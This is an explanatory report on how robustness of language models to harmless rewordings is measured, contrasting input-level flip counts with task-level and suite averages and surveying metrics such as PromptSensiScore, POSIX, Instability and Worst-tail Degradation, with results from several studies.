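# Input-level and task-level robustness of language models, and how audits use them

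## Inputs, tasks and the order of averaging

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its robustness is the degree to which it still answers correctly when the input changes in a way that doesn't change the correct answer, such as when someone rewords a question, misspells a word, or pastes an irrelevant paragraph in front of the question.

Kumar and Mishra's survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), uses "robustness" more broadly, to also include resistance to deliberate attacks and good performance on data unlike the training data. Harmless changes are a narrower case and easier to score, because the answer key stays valid. The standard, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues put it in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), is that "meaning-preserving rephrasings should yield meaning-preserving outputs".

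To test robustness, an evaluator runs a model on a set of questions twice, once as written and once with a change to the input, and compares the results. The model can get the same score on both runs even if its result changed on a fifth of the questions. Whether it counts as stable then depends on whether the evaluator averages the results before or after comparing them. This matters most in an audit, a structured examination of a model that supports a decision about its use by someone accountable for that decision. For example, an unchanged average is not enough for an official who approves a model for sorting benefit claims, because the official needs to know whether a claimant's spelling can change the outcome.

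The basic test came to language processing from software engineering, where testers had long used "metamorphic" tests. These check whether a program's outputs on related inputs relate to each other as they should, even when nobody knows the right output for either. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this idea in a testing method called CheckList. Its invariance test changes an input in a way that keeps the correct label the same, and checks that the prediction stays the same too. Earlier researchers had tried typing noise and changes of personal names separately; CheckList put such tests into one framework that works for many kinds of task. Ribeiro and colleagues ran it on commercial systems that classify the sentiment of a text. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed the predicted sentiment 20.8% of the time for Google's system and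 7.0% of the time for Microsoft's, counting only cases where the predicted probability also moved by more than 0.1. They also complained that the "single aggregate statistic" of ordinary benchmarks makes it hard to see where a model fails. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark suite, applied the same principle more strictly, scoring each question by the model's worst result across several small changes such as misspellings and altered capitals.

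### One table, three levels

Nearly every measure of robustness to harmless changes starts from the same table of results. Each row is an input, meaning a question or request with its own correct answer or required behaviour. The columns are the original wording and its variants, which are changed versions that should leave the correct answer the same. Each cell holds 1 if the model responded correctly and 0 otherwise. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) formalises this setup, with a 0-or-1 score for each pairing of a prompt template and a question. Averaging over the questions gives each template's score.

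A very small table of this kind could look as follows.

| Task | Input | Original wording | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows fall into tasks. A task is a set of inputs that call for the same kind of work, such as one benchmark or one use within a product, and all the tasks in an evaluation together make up the suite. Three levels of measurement follow from the table:

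- An input-level measure works along the rows. It compares the results on each input first and averages afterwards. The simplest one counts flips, inputs whose result changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Between the original wording and rewording 1, inputs 2 and 3 flip.
- A task-level measure works down the columns, one task at a time. It averages within each task and then compares the averages. Task A rises from one right to two, and task B falls from two to one.
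- The suite average takes each column whole. The model gets three of four right under both wordings.

The order of averaging would make no difference if evaluators kept the plus and minus signs, because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages. Input-level and task-level results can differ when a step in the calculation drops the sign, as an absolute value does, or picks out the worst case. Gains on some inputs can offset losses on others if that step comes after the averaging, but not if it comes before.

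Not every changed answer is a flip, because a model can move from one wrong answer to another. CheckList's invariance test counts these changes too and, unlike a flip count, does not need an answer key.

Names for these levels vary. An input is also called an "instance", "example", "item", "question" or "case". Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe benchmarks as sets of tasks and tasks as sets of instances, which is close to the usage here. In research on agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools), "task" often means a single assignment, and so a single row. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use it that way in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where they run each "task" several times and compute its success rate. Each of their "per-task" figures is therefore for one input rather than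 an average over many inputs.

### What changes and where the averaging happens

"Task-level" also has a second, more confusing meaning, which refers to the part of the prompt being changed rather than to how robustness is measured. Many test prompts combine an instruction shared by all the inputs in a task with material for the particular case. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, call these the "task-level instruction" and the "case-level input". In their example, the instruction tells the model to act as a customer service representative, and the case is a customer who has been unable to sign in for four days. An evaluator can reword either part or both. Cao and colleagues object that earlier work reworded only the shared instruction, while real users rarely separate the two. For their benchmark, they therefore paraphrase each complete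 query ten times and take the worst result for each query before averaging.

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, edit characters or replace words in the shared instruction and leave the data samples unchanged. Their measure, the Performance Drop Rate, is one minus the ratio of correct answers after the change to correct answers before it, counted over the whole dataset. Both the change and the averaging are at the task level, which may be why the two senses of "task-level" are easily confused.

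The choice of what to reword is separate from the choice of how to compare the results. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rewords the shared template but compares the results input by input. Rabanser and colleagues paraphrase the prompts of individual assignments but compare overall accuracy. The four designs cover all four combinations of these choices.

| | Compare results on each input, then average | Average first, then compare |
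|---|---|---|
| Change the shared instruction | Zhuo and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Change the individual input | Cao and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues |

From here on, "task-level" refers only to where the averaging happens. Whether the instruction or the individual inputs are changed still affects the results. A damaged instruction applies to every sample, and Agrawal and colleagues point out that it could make a model misunderstand the task and fail on all of them. Changes to individual inputs have no such common cause, so there is less reason to expect their effects to go in the same direction.

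### Two tasks that cancel

For example, a suite might have two tasks with 50 inputs each. The model gets 40 right in each task under the original wording. An evaluator then rewords every input and runs the model again. In task A, eight wrong answers become right and two right answers become wrong. In task B, two wrong answers become right and eight right answers become wrong.

| | Right before | Gains | Losses | Right after | Change in score | Flips |
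|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A (50 inputs) | 40 | 8 | 2 | 46 | +12 points | 10 (20%) |
| Task B (50 inputs) | 40 | 2 | 8 | 34 | −12 points | 10 (20%) |
| Suite (100 inputs) | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 points | 20 (20%) |

The suite average is 80% before and after rewording, so by that measure rewording has no effect. But the score on task A rises from 80% to 92% and the score on task B falls from 80% to 68%, which is a serious problem for a company that uses the model only for task B. Rewording also changes the result on 20 of the 100 questions, which is consistent with both the unchanged average and the changes in task scores.

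Gains on some inputs offset losses on others, so the average barely moves. This cancellation happened twice. Within task A, the two losses offset two of the eight gains, so a flip rate of 20% produced a rise of only 12 points. Task B had the same numbers with gains and losses swapped, so its score fell by 12 points. When the evaluator then pooled the tasks, A's rise offset B's fall, leaving no net change.

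The ratio scores from the literature behave the same way on these numbers. The Performance Drop Rate is −0.15 for task A, 0.15 for task B and zero for the two pooled. The prompt-robustness score of Rabanser and colleagues is accuracy on the paraphrased prompts divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. The pooled suite scores 80/80, or 1. Task A alone also scores 1, because the cap cuts 46/40 down, although ten of its 50 inputs flipped. The score is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether accuracy falls overall, but it cannot detect flips that offset each other, so a score of 1 is not evidence that there were none.

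A reader also can't work out the number of flips from the averages. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right each time, there may have been no flips, or all 20 wrong answers may have become right while 20 right ones became wrong. The published scores are therefore consistent with any flip rate from 0% to 40%. Finding the actual rate requires the full table of results, which few papers provide. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis which found that just 4% of papers at top AI venues fully report their evaluation results.

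### The general rule

The ordering in the example, 0 then 12 then 20, is no accident of the numbers. Write dᵢ for the change on input i, so that dᵢ is +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 if the result stays the same. Let task t have nₜ inputs and the suite N inputs in all. The change in the score of task t is then

Dₜ = (1/nₜ) · Σ dᵢ, summing over the inputs in that task,

and the change in the suite average is

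D = (1/N) · Σ dᵢ = Σ (nₜ/N) · Dₜ.

The second form says that the suite's change is the average of the tasks' changes, with each task weighted by its size. Now the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, a fact that mathematicians call the triangle inequality. Applying it first to the sum over tasks, and then to the sum over inputs inside each task, gives

|D| ≤ Σ (nₜ/N) · |Dₜ| ≤ (1/N) · Σ |dᵢ|.

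The absolute change in the suite average is at most the mean absolute change per task, weighted by task size. That weighted mean is at most the mean absolute change per input, which equals the flip rate when answers are scored right or wrong.

The same proof works for graded scores and for probabilities. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) defines both ends of the chain for a model's probability of answering correctly. It reports that irrelevant text changed the average accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.5 by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, while the model became more likely to answer some questions correctly and less likely to answer others correctly.

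If a set of N inputs has g gains and l losses, its flip rate is (g + l)/N and the absolute change in its score is |g − l|/N. The difference between the two is the amount that cancels, which is twice the smaller of g and l, divided by N. For the suite above, this is 2 × 10/100, or 20 points. For task A, it is 2 × 2/50, or 8 points, the difference between a flip rate of 20% and a score change of 12 points.

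The two sides of the second inequality are equal when, within each task, every flip goes in the same direction. The first becomes an equality when no task rises while another falls. Either can hold without the other:

- If both tasks gain eight and lose two, the suite rises by 12 points, the mean task change is 12 points and the flip rate is 20%. All the cancellation is inside the tasks.
- If task A gains ten with no losses and task B loses ten with no gains, the three figures are 0, 20 and 20. All the cancellation is between the tasks.

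All three agree only if every flip in the suite goes the same way. An unchanged suite average therefore shows stability only if nothing flipped.

Burnell and colleagues note that a simple average across tasks treats every task as equally important, so in BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, sports understanding counts as much as causal reasoning. An evaluator may have good reason to weight tasks equally, but the rule holds only if all three levels use the same weights. Suppose one task has 10 inputs and another has 990, and the only flips are five losses in the small task. The small task's score falls by 50 points and the large task's score does not change, so the equal-weighted mean task change is 25 points, while the flip rate over all inputs is 0.5%. The mean task change exceeds the flip rate only because the two figures weight the inputs differently. Averaging the two tasks' flip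 rates with equal weights gives 25%, which restores the order.

Real models are far from equality. The clearest demonstration comes from a small change that most evaluators do not know they are making. Many open models come with a template that writes today's date into the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date. They tested six models on four benchmarks, scoring 96 questions for each combination under each of nine dates on which a real evaluation could plausibly be run. They ran the models without random sampling, and rerunning the baseline date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference between two dates comes from the date.

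Between two such dates, a median of 6.6% of questions flipped, while accuracy changed by a median of 2.3 points. In one of the more extreme combinations, SmolLM3 on a set of programming problems, 20.5% of the problems flipped and the score changed by 3.5 points. By the formula above, an average of about 12% of the problems flipped in the more common direction and 8.5% in the other. On the two benchmarks where Zahran and colleagues could extract a short final answer, that answer changed on about 1.4 times as many questions as flipped.

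The date probably doesn't disrupt models more than other harmless text in the same place would, and Zahran and colleagues do not claim that it does. Moving the date by one day flipped a median of 4.3% of questions, about as many as changing the batch size, the number of questions that the computer processes together.

Opposing changes can also cancel when the model changes and the inputs stay the same. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between an original model and a compressed version, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Compression is not a harmless rewording, so these figures are not evidence about robustness to wording, but they show that identical scores do not establish identical results on each question.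 Singh adds that the net change is what remains after opposing changes cancel, so it is least informative when two sets of results are most alike. This also applies to rewording, where claims that a change made no difference rely on such cases.

### Dilution

Most papers on this subject warn about cancellation. Counting flips solves that failure but not a second one.

Suppose a suite has 1,000 inputs, and a rewording turns 20 right answers into wrong ones. The flip rate is 2%, which many evaluators would report as a minor sensitivity. That may be fair if the 20 inputs are scattered across the suite. But if those 20 inputs make up one entire task, the flip rate is still 2% even though the model's accuracy on that task has fallen from 100% to zero.

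Every flip here is a loss, so nothing cancels and the rule holds with equality: the suite average falls by 2 points, the size-weighted mean task change is 2 points, and the flip rate is 2%. An auditor who knew only about cancellation would be reassured that all three agree. The problem is dilution, where averaging over a large group makes a failure concentrated in a small one look minor. Absolute values prevent only cancellation, so the evaluator also has to group the results by task and report each task separately, or at least report the worst one.

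Weighting every task equally does not reliably help. If the other 980 inputs form a single task, the equal-weighted mean change is 50 points, which is easy to notice, but if they form 49 tasks of 20 inputs each, it is again only 2 points.

Dilution also occurs in ordinary accuracy scores, where no input has been reworded. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* likewise warns that its own accuracy scores are averages over test questions, so a minority group could fare badly even when the average is high. In robustness testing, the group at risk is the one whose inputs the change happens to break, and it need not match a demographic group or any other group the evaluator had in mind.

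Grouping is harder than taking an absolute value because someone has to choose the groups, and the table contains only the groups that someone thought to label. If the 20 failures are spread across 20 tasks, one in each, and every failed question contains a date, a breakdown by task will show 20 small dips and no pattern. Burnell and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers annotate each input with the features that might matter, so that results can be broken down in other ways. They also warn that dividing results into small groups produces apparent findings that are only artefacts of the data. They advise using many varied inputs, naming the important features in advance where possible, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

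An evaluator who groups inputs by task still needs the absolute value. A task of 20 inputs with five gains and five losses has the same score as before, even when it is scored apart from the other tasks. To guard against both failures, the evaluator has to count gains and losses separately within each group.

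## Measuring the change on each input

Counting flips requires two wordings of a question and an answer key. An evaluator who has tried twelve wordings must find a way to combine the results, and one who has no answer key, or whose model writes whole paragraphs, cannot count flips. Researchers have built several input-level measures for these situations. The measures differ mainly in whether they require correct answers, the model's probabilities, or many runs of the same question.

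### Every pair of wordings

PromptSensiScore, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the flip count to any number of wordings. For each input, the evaluator takes every pair of wordings, finds the absolute difference between the two results, and averages these differences. The score for a dataset is the average over its inputs:

Sᵢ = (2 / n(n − 1)) · Σ |Yᵢ(a) − Yᵢ(b)|, summing over all pairs of wordings a and b

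PromptSensiScore = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ

Here n is the number of wordings, n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, and Yᵢ(a) is the result on input i under wording a. When each result is either right or wrong, an input that the model gets right under k wordings has k(n − k) pairs whose results differ. In this case, PromptSensiScore is the flip rate averaged over all pairs of wordings.

Zhuo and colleagues used twelve templates, which make 66 pairs. An input that fails under one template has 11 disagreeing pairs and scores 0.17. An input that fails under six has 36 disagreeing pairs and scores 0.55, the maximum, so a score of 0.5 is nearly as bad as possible. An input that fails under all twelve scores zero, the same as one that always succeeds.

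Zhuo and colleagues criticize earlier work for overlooking variation on single instances. They give the example of a model that looks robust when measured over a whole dataset but not when measured on each instance.

| Input | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Sᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
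| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

Accuracy is the same under all four templates, but the result on every input changes between templates. The PromptSensiScore is 0.67, the highest possible with four templates. A model that always got inputs 1 and 2 right and inputs 3 and 4 wrong would have the same four accuracies but a PromptSensiScore of zero.

Researchers still use PromptSensiScore. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compares it with an approximate upper limit on how much rewording a prompt can change the log-probability of the correct answer. The limit is how steeply that log-probability changes with the model's internal state, multiplied by the distance between the internal states that the two wordings produce. On small open models, the limit correlated strongly with the score. Liu and Chu had expected a good model to bring the internal states of equivalent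 wordings closer together as it processes them, as image classifiers do with pictures of the same thing. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance instead grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones.

### Without an answer key

Labelled data is expensive, and a company that has just put a classifier into service may have none. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a measure for this case, which they call sensitivity. The evaluator rephrases the task description many times (they used 30 versions), runs the classifier on each input under every version, and works out p(c), the average probability of each class c. For a classifier that returns only a label, this is the share of versions that produced c. Sensitivity is the entropy of these shares, scaled by the number of classes C:

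S = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c) / ln C

It is 0 if the model always picks the same class and 1 if its choices are spread evenly over all the classes. With six classes, an even split between two gives 0.39.

Errica and colleagues used sensitivity to find and fix a problem in a prompt. They had Llama 3 sort questions by the kind of answer each one calls for, then ranked the questions by sensitivity, which required no labels. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, such as when someone invented the telephone. The prompt left unclear whether a date counted as a number, so they added a sentence specifying that it did. Across the ten questions and 30 rephrasings, correct answers rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. They tested the fix on the same questions that had suggested it, so the gain on other date questions could be smaller.

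Their second measure, consistency, does need labels. It compares two inputs, x and x′, that belong to the same correct class:

Consistency = 1 − ½ · Σ |p(c given x) − p(c given x′)|

High consistency alongside noticeable sensitivity means that rewording the prompt causes similar mistakes across the class, so a better prompt may fix many at once. Low consistency means that the mistakes vary from input to input, and Errica and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be at fault. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) where sensitivity exceeded 0.05. Neither measures accuracy, so a classifier that gives every input the same label scores perfectly on both.

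For longer answers there are no classes to count. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, used the probabilities that the model assigns to its own responses. The model first writes a response yⱼ to each wording xⱼ. The evaluator then computes how probable that same response would have been under every other wording xᵢ. For one input with n wordings, the index is

ψ = (1 / n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log [P(yⱼ given xᵢ) / P(yⱼ given xⱼ)]|

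where Lⱼ is the length of the response in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. The POSIX score of a dataset is the average of ψ over its inputs.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.67 for template changes and from 0.07 to 0.53 for spelling errors. Llama-2-7b scored 1.12 for template changes, which in natural logarithms means the probability of a response typically changed by a factor of three per token. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut that score to 0.51. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect for six of the eight models.

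Computing the POSIX index requires the model's probability for text that the evaluator supplies, which many commercial services do not provide. With 21 wordings, it also takes 420 comparisons per input. The index can be high even when the answer never changes, because Chatterjee and colleagues deliberately count a change in confidence as sensitivity. Such a change matters little to someone who receives the same text every time, so an auditor should treat a high score as a warning and look for changed answers before calling it a failure.

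Label-free measures also detect changes from one wrong answer to another, which a flip count leaves out. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports a possible example. Under one kind of prompt change, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed their answers on about 19.5% of questions, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen switching more often between wrong answers. However, Qwen could also have lost less accuracy because more of its answers changed from wrong to right. Only separate counts of wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes could distinguish these explanations.

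In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure changes that may not show in the model's answer. They mask words of a question in every combination, use the results to split the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words, and compare these contributions under two templates. Even when the final answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important contributions in their case studies changed sign or changed substantially in size. Their measure runs from 0 to 2, and the most stable of 50 open models scored 1.27. It is unclear how an auditor should use this result, since instability that never reaches the output harms nobody, but the method could help a developer who wants to know why a model is fragile.

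These measures can also rank models differently. Qin and colleagues found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive. Chatterjee and colleagues found that neither size nor instruction training reliably reduced sensitivity, and that instruction-trained models were often more sensitive on open-ended requests. Both found that a single worked example in the prompt usually helped a great deal. Saying that one model is "less prompt-sensitive" than another therefore means little without specifying the measure.

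### Irrelevant text before the question

Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models with a different change, adding meaningless text before the unaltered question. The text consisted of pseudo-words, which were random strings of three to eight letters. They filtered out anything resembling common English so that the text could not contain a hint or a contradiction.

They made ten such contexts of 10,000 tokens each. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each context. Another model graded the roughly 540,000 responses.

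Write sᵢ₀ for the probability that a model answers question i correctly without added text, and sᵢⱼ for the probability with context j. The change on question i, over M contexts, is

Δᵢ = (1/M) · Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

Zhang and colleagues define two measures from these changes:

Instability = (1/N) · Σ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail Degradation = −(1/m) · Σ Δᵢ, summing over the m questions with the lowest Δᵢ

With m set to 10% of the questions (50 of 500), Worst-tail Degradation is the average loss on the 50 questions with the largest losses. This limits how much less-affected questions dilute the average.

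Opposite effects on the same question can still cancel out, because instability averages over the ten contexts before taking the absolute value. If a model normally gets a question right half the time, but always gets it right after five of the contexts and never after the other five, then Δᵢ is zero. Instability therefore measures the effect of irrelevant text in general on a question, and can understate the effect of any particular text.

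| Measure | Correct answers? | Model's probabilities? | Repeated runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSensiScore (Zhuo and colleagues) | Yes | No | Only if outputs vary between runs |
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | No | No | Only if outputs vary between runs |
| Consistency (Errica and colleagues) | Yes | No | Only if outputs vary between runs |
| POSIX (Chatterjee and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
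| Interaction-based measure (Qin and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No, but many masked copies of each input |
| Instability, Worst-tail Degradation (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Either probabilities or repeated runs | Either probabilities or repeated runs |

### Subtracting the noise

Commercial models usually give somewhat different answers each time, which alone makes both measures positive. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 runs will typically differ by about 13 points even when nothing has changed. Instability counts every such difference as positive, and Worst-tail Degradation selects the unluckiest tenth of inputs.

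Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor from the runs without added text:

1. For each question, take the 20 results without added text.
2. Draw from them at random, with replacement, one pretend baseline group and ten pretend context groups, of the same sizes as the real ones.
3. Compute Instability and Worst-tail Degradation from the pretend groups. Any change they show is chance, because all the groups come from the same condition.
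4. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the results to get the two noise floors.
5. Subtract each floor from the value measured in the real experiment.

For OpenAI's gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the raw Instability was 6.7 points and the floor was 2.1, which leaves 4.6. The raw Worst-tail Degradation was 36.8 points and the floor was 10.6, which leaves 26.2. For gpt-5.5 on GPQA, noise accounted for more than half of the raw Worst-tail Degradation, 16.8 of 28.9 points.

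Ignoring how often models change their answers on a rerun can reverse a comparison between them. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) changed the labelled examples that models saw before judging a picture. After this change, gpt-5.5 gave a different answer on 11.4% of items and claude-sonnet-4.6 on 6.8%. But when rerun with the same examples, gpt-5.5 still changed 9.1% of its answers, while claude-sonnet-4.6 changed only 1.5%. The choice of examples therefore probably affected claude-sonnet-4.6 more, even though it changed fewer answers overall.

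The subtraction is crude and seems to remove too much. When a question has a large real change, chance is about as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it, but the correction still subtracts the full floor. On GPQA, for example, the average accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell by 2.1 points while its corrected Instability was 1.2. The corrected figure must be too low, because the average change can never exceed the average absolute change.

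Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that avoids subtraction. They used half of the trials to select the worst tenth of the questions and the other half to measure how far scores on those questions fell, so that bad luck in the selection could not carry over into the measurement. This gave a higher Worst-tail Degradation than subtraction did in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The corrected figures are therefore more likely to understate the damage than to exaggerate it.

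### Small averages, large tails

The table shows a selection of the results. All changes are in percentage points, and the last two columns are corrected for noise.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.5, GPQA | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
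| gpt-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| gpt-4.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8% | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

gpt-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning. Its average change was at most 0.9 points, but its worst-tail loss was up to 12.2 points. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 3 points on average on GPQA, a drop many evaluators would accept, but its chance of a correct answer fell by 53.2 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions.

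Most questions showed little change. On MMLU-Pro, the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change. The questions in these tails are not necessarily hard. When asked which team finished second in a particular Champions League group, gpt-5.4 correctly named Liverpool without the added text but wrongly named Napoli with it. On another question, the model misapplied a rule about short-term losses to the price of a saw, but applied the rule correctly when the nonsense text preceded the question.

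Besides pseudo-words, gpt-5.4 was also unstable after random web pages, random tokens and earlier exchanges about unrelated questions. The earlier exchanges caused the highest Instability, and they are the most like ordinary use, whereas few users will paste 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words into a prompt. Cancellation also appears with much smaller edits. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making meaning-preserving edits, reports that swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers from each model tested but left every model's accuracy almost unchanged.

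### Each model has its own fragile questions

Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text affects largely different questions in different models, so an auditor can't identify the fragile questions once and test each new model only on those. The changes Δᵢ had an average correlation of 0.00 between pairs of models on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The lists of worst-hit questions also hardly overlapped. On MMLU-Pro, two models' worst 50 questions had about eight in common on average, compared with about five expected by chance.

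An auditor who kept one model's worst 50 questions and ran only those on the next model would therefore miss about 42 of the next model's worst 50. The new model might look stable only because the auditor tested it on the wrong questions. Even updating a model may make the list useless. In a smaller test with open models, the changes in the base version of Gemma and in its post-trained version had a correlation of 0.01.

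Noise can hide a real correlation, so Zhang and colleagues split the trials in half and correlated each model's changes in one half with its changes in the other. The average correlation was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. The check is less convincing on Humanity's Last Exam, where the average correlation between halves was only 0.50.

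However, *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), which tested models on questions about slightly altered images, found some overlap between models. Of the 41 inputs on which GPT-5.5 changed its answer, 31 also changed the answer of the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. But that count includes changes in either direction, whereas Zhang and colleagues correlated signed gains and losses. Two models could be unsure about the same questions and still move in opposite directions on them. Consistent with this explanation, Zhang and colleagues found that the more uncertain gpt-5.4 was about a question beforehand, the larger its change tended to be (a correlation of 0.21 when uncertainty and change were measured on separate runs), but uncertainty did not predict whether the model would improve or get worse. An auditor might therefore use another model's list of changed inputs to decide where to add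 runs, but would still need to test the new model on the full set.

Three other models flagged ambiguous or incomplete questions, but their flags had no relationship with how much gpt-5.4's results changed, so reading through the questions for ambiguity would not help either.

Even for a single model, which questions change depends on the irrelevant text added. On MMLU-Pro, the changes after one kind of text partly matched those after another, with an average correlation of 0.37. For gpt-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens of pseudo-words were almost uncorrelated with those after 10,000 tokens (0.08).

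### Reading the figures with care

A model with low baseline accuracy can show a small degradation because it has few correct answers to lose. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had a Worst-tail Degradation of only 5.4 points, which looks better than gpt-5.5's 10.0 on MMLU-Pro. But gpt-4.1 got only 3.8% right at baseline. Its loss in the worst tail amounts to about 14% of all its correct answers, while gpt-5.5's amounts to just over 1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise reading both measures alongside baseline accuracy.

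*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that performance explains 92.4% of the variance in robustness across models and datasets. Some of that link is arithmetic, since a model that gets everything right never switches between right and wrong answers. Even if the link holds well over a wide range of accuracies, accuracy alone may be of little use for choosing between two similar models. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5 scored 81.2% and 80.2%, but gpt-5.4 lost more than twice as much in its worst tail.

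High Instability can also come mostly from gains or mostly from losses, rather than from the two cancelling out. The result for gemini-3.1-flash-lite on GPQA, 13.6, is the highest in the study, but the model's average also rose by 8.5 points. Together, these figures imply gains of roughly 11 points and losses of roughly 2.5, so most of the movement was a real improvement that the average already showed. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA, most of the movement was a decline, since the average fell by 5.9 points and Instability was 6.9. The average showed far less of the movement for gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, where gains and losses of about 2 points each left no net change. Evaluators should report the signed average next to Instability so readers can tell these cases apart.

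Reasoning is the largest reservation about the headline figures. Zhang and colleagues ran the models without it, or at the lowest setting where they could not switch it off, while many products let a model work through a problem before answering. On MMLU-Pro, raising gpt-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures and brought it close to gpt-5.5. Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step had a similar effect:

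| gpt-4.1 | Instability, before → after | Worst-tail Degradation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 → 1.3 | 19.7 → 6.4 |
| GPQA | 5.6 → 2.3 | 22.7 → 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 → 0.8 | 5.4 → 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 → 1.7 | 11.8 → 7.6 |

The benefit was smaller on SimpleQA, perhaps because thinking longer does not help a model that has failed to recall a fact. Raising effort from medium to high did not reduce Worst-tail Degradation for either gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5. At high effort, gpt-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

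Longer text generally made both measures worse, though even 10 tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect. The worst-tail loss of gpt-5.4 kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while that of gpt-5.5 levelled off after 100. An auditor therefore has to test a product at the reasoning setting its users will get and with prompts of typical length, because figures from other settings could be too high or too low.

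## Best, typical and worst results across rewordings

Someone deciding whether to approve a product may care less about how much its results change than about how many questions it gets right however people word them. An evaluator who tests several wordings of each input can calculate three scores. Best-case accuracy is the share of inputs the model gets right under at least one wording. Average accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right. Strict accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right under every wording.

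In the four-input table at the start of this report, every input succeeds under at least one of the three wordings, so best-case accuracy is 100%. Eight of the twelve cells hold a 1, so average accuracy is 67%. Only input 4 succeeds under all three wordings, so strict accuracy is 25%.

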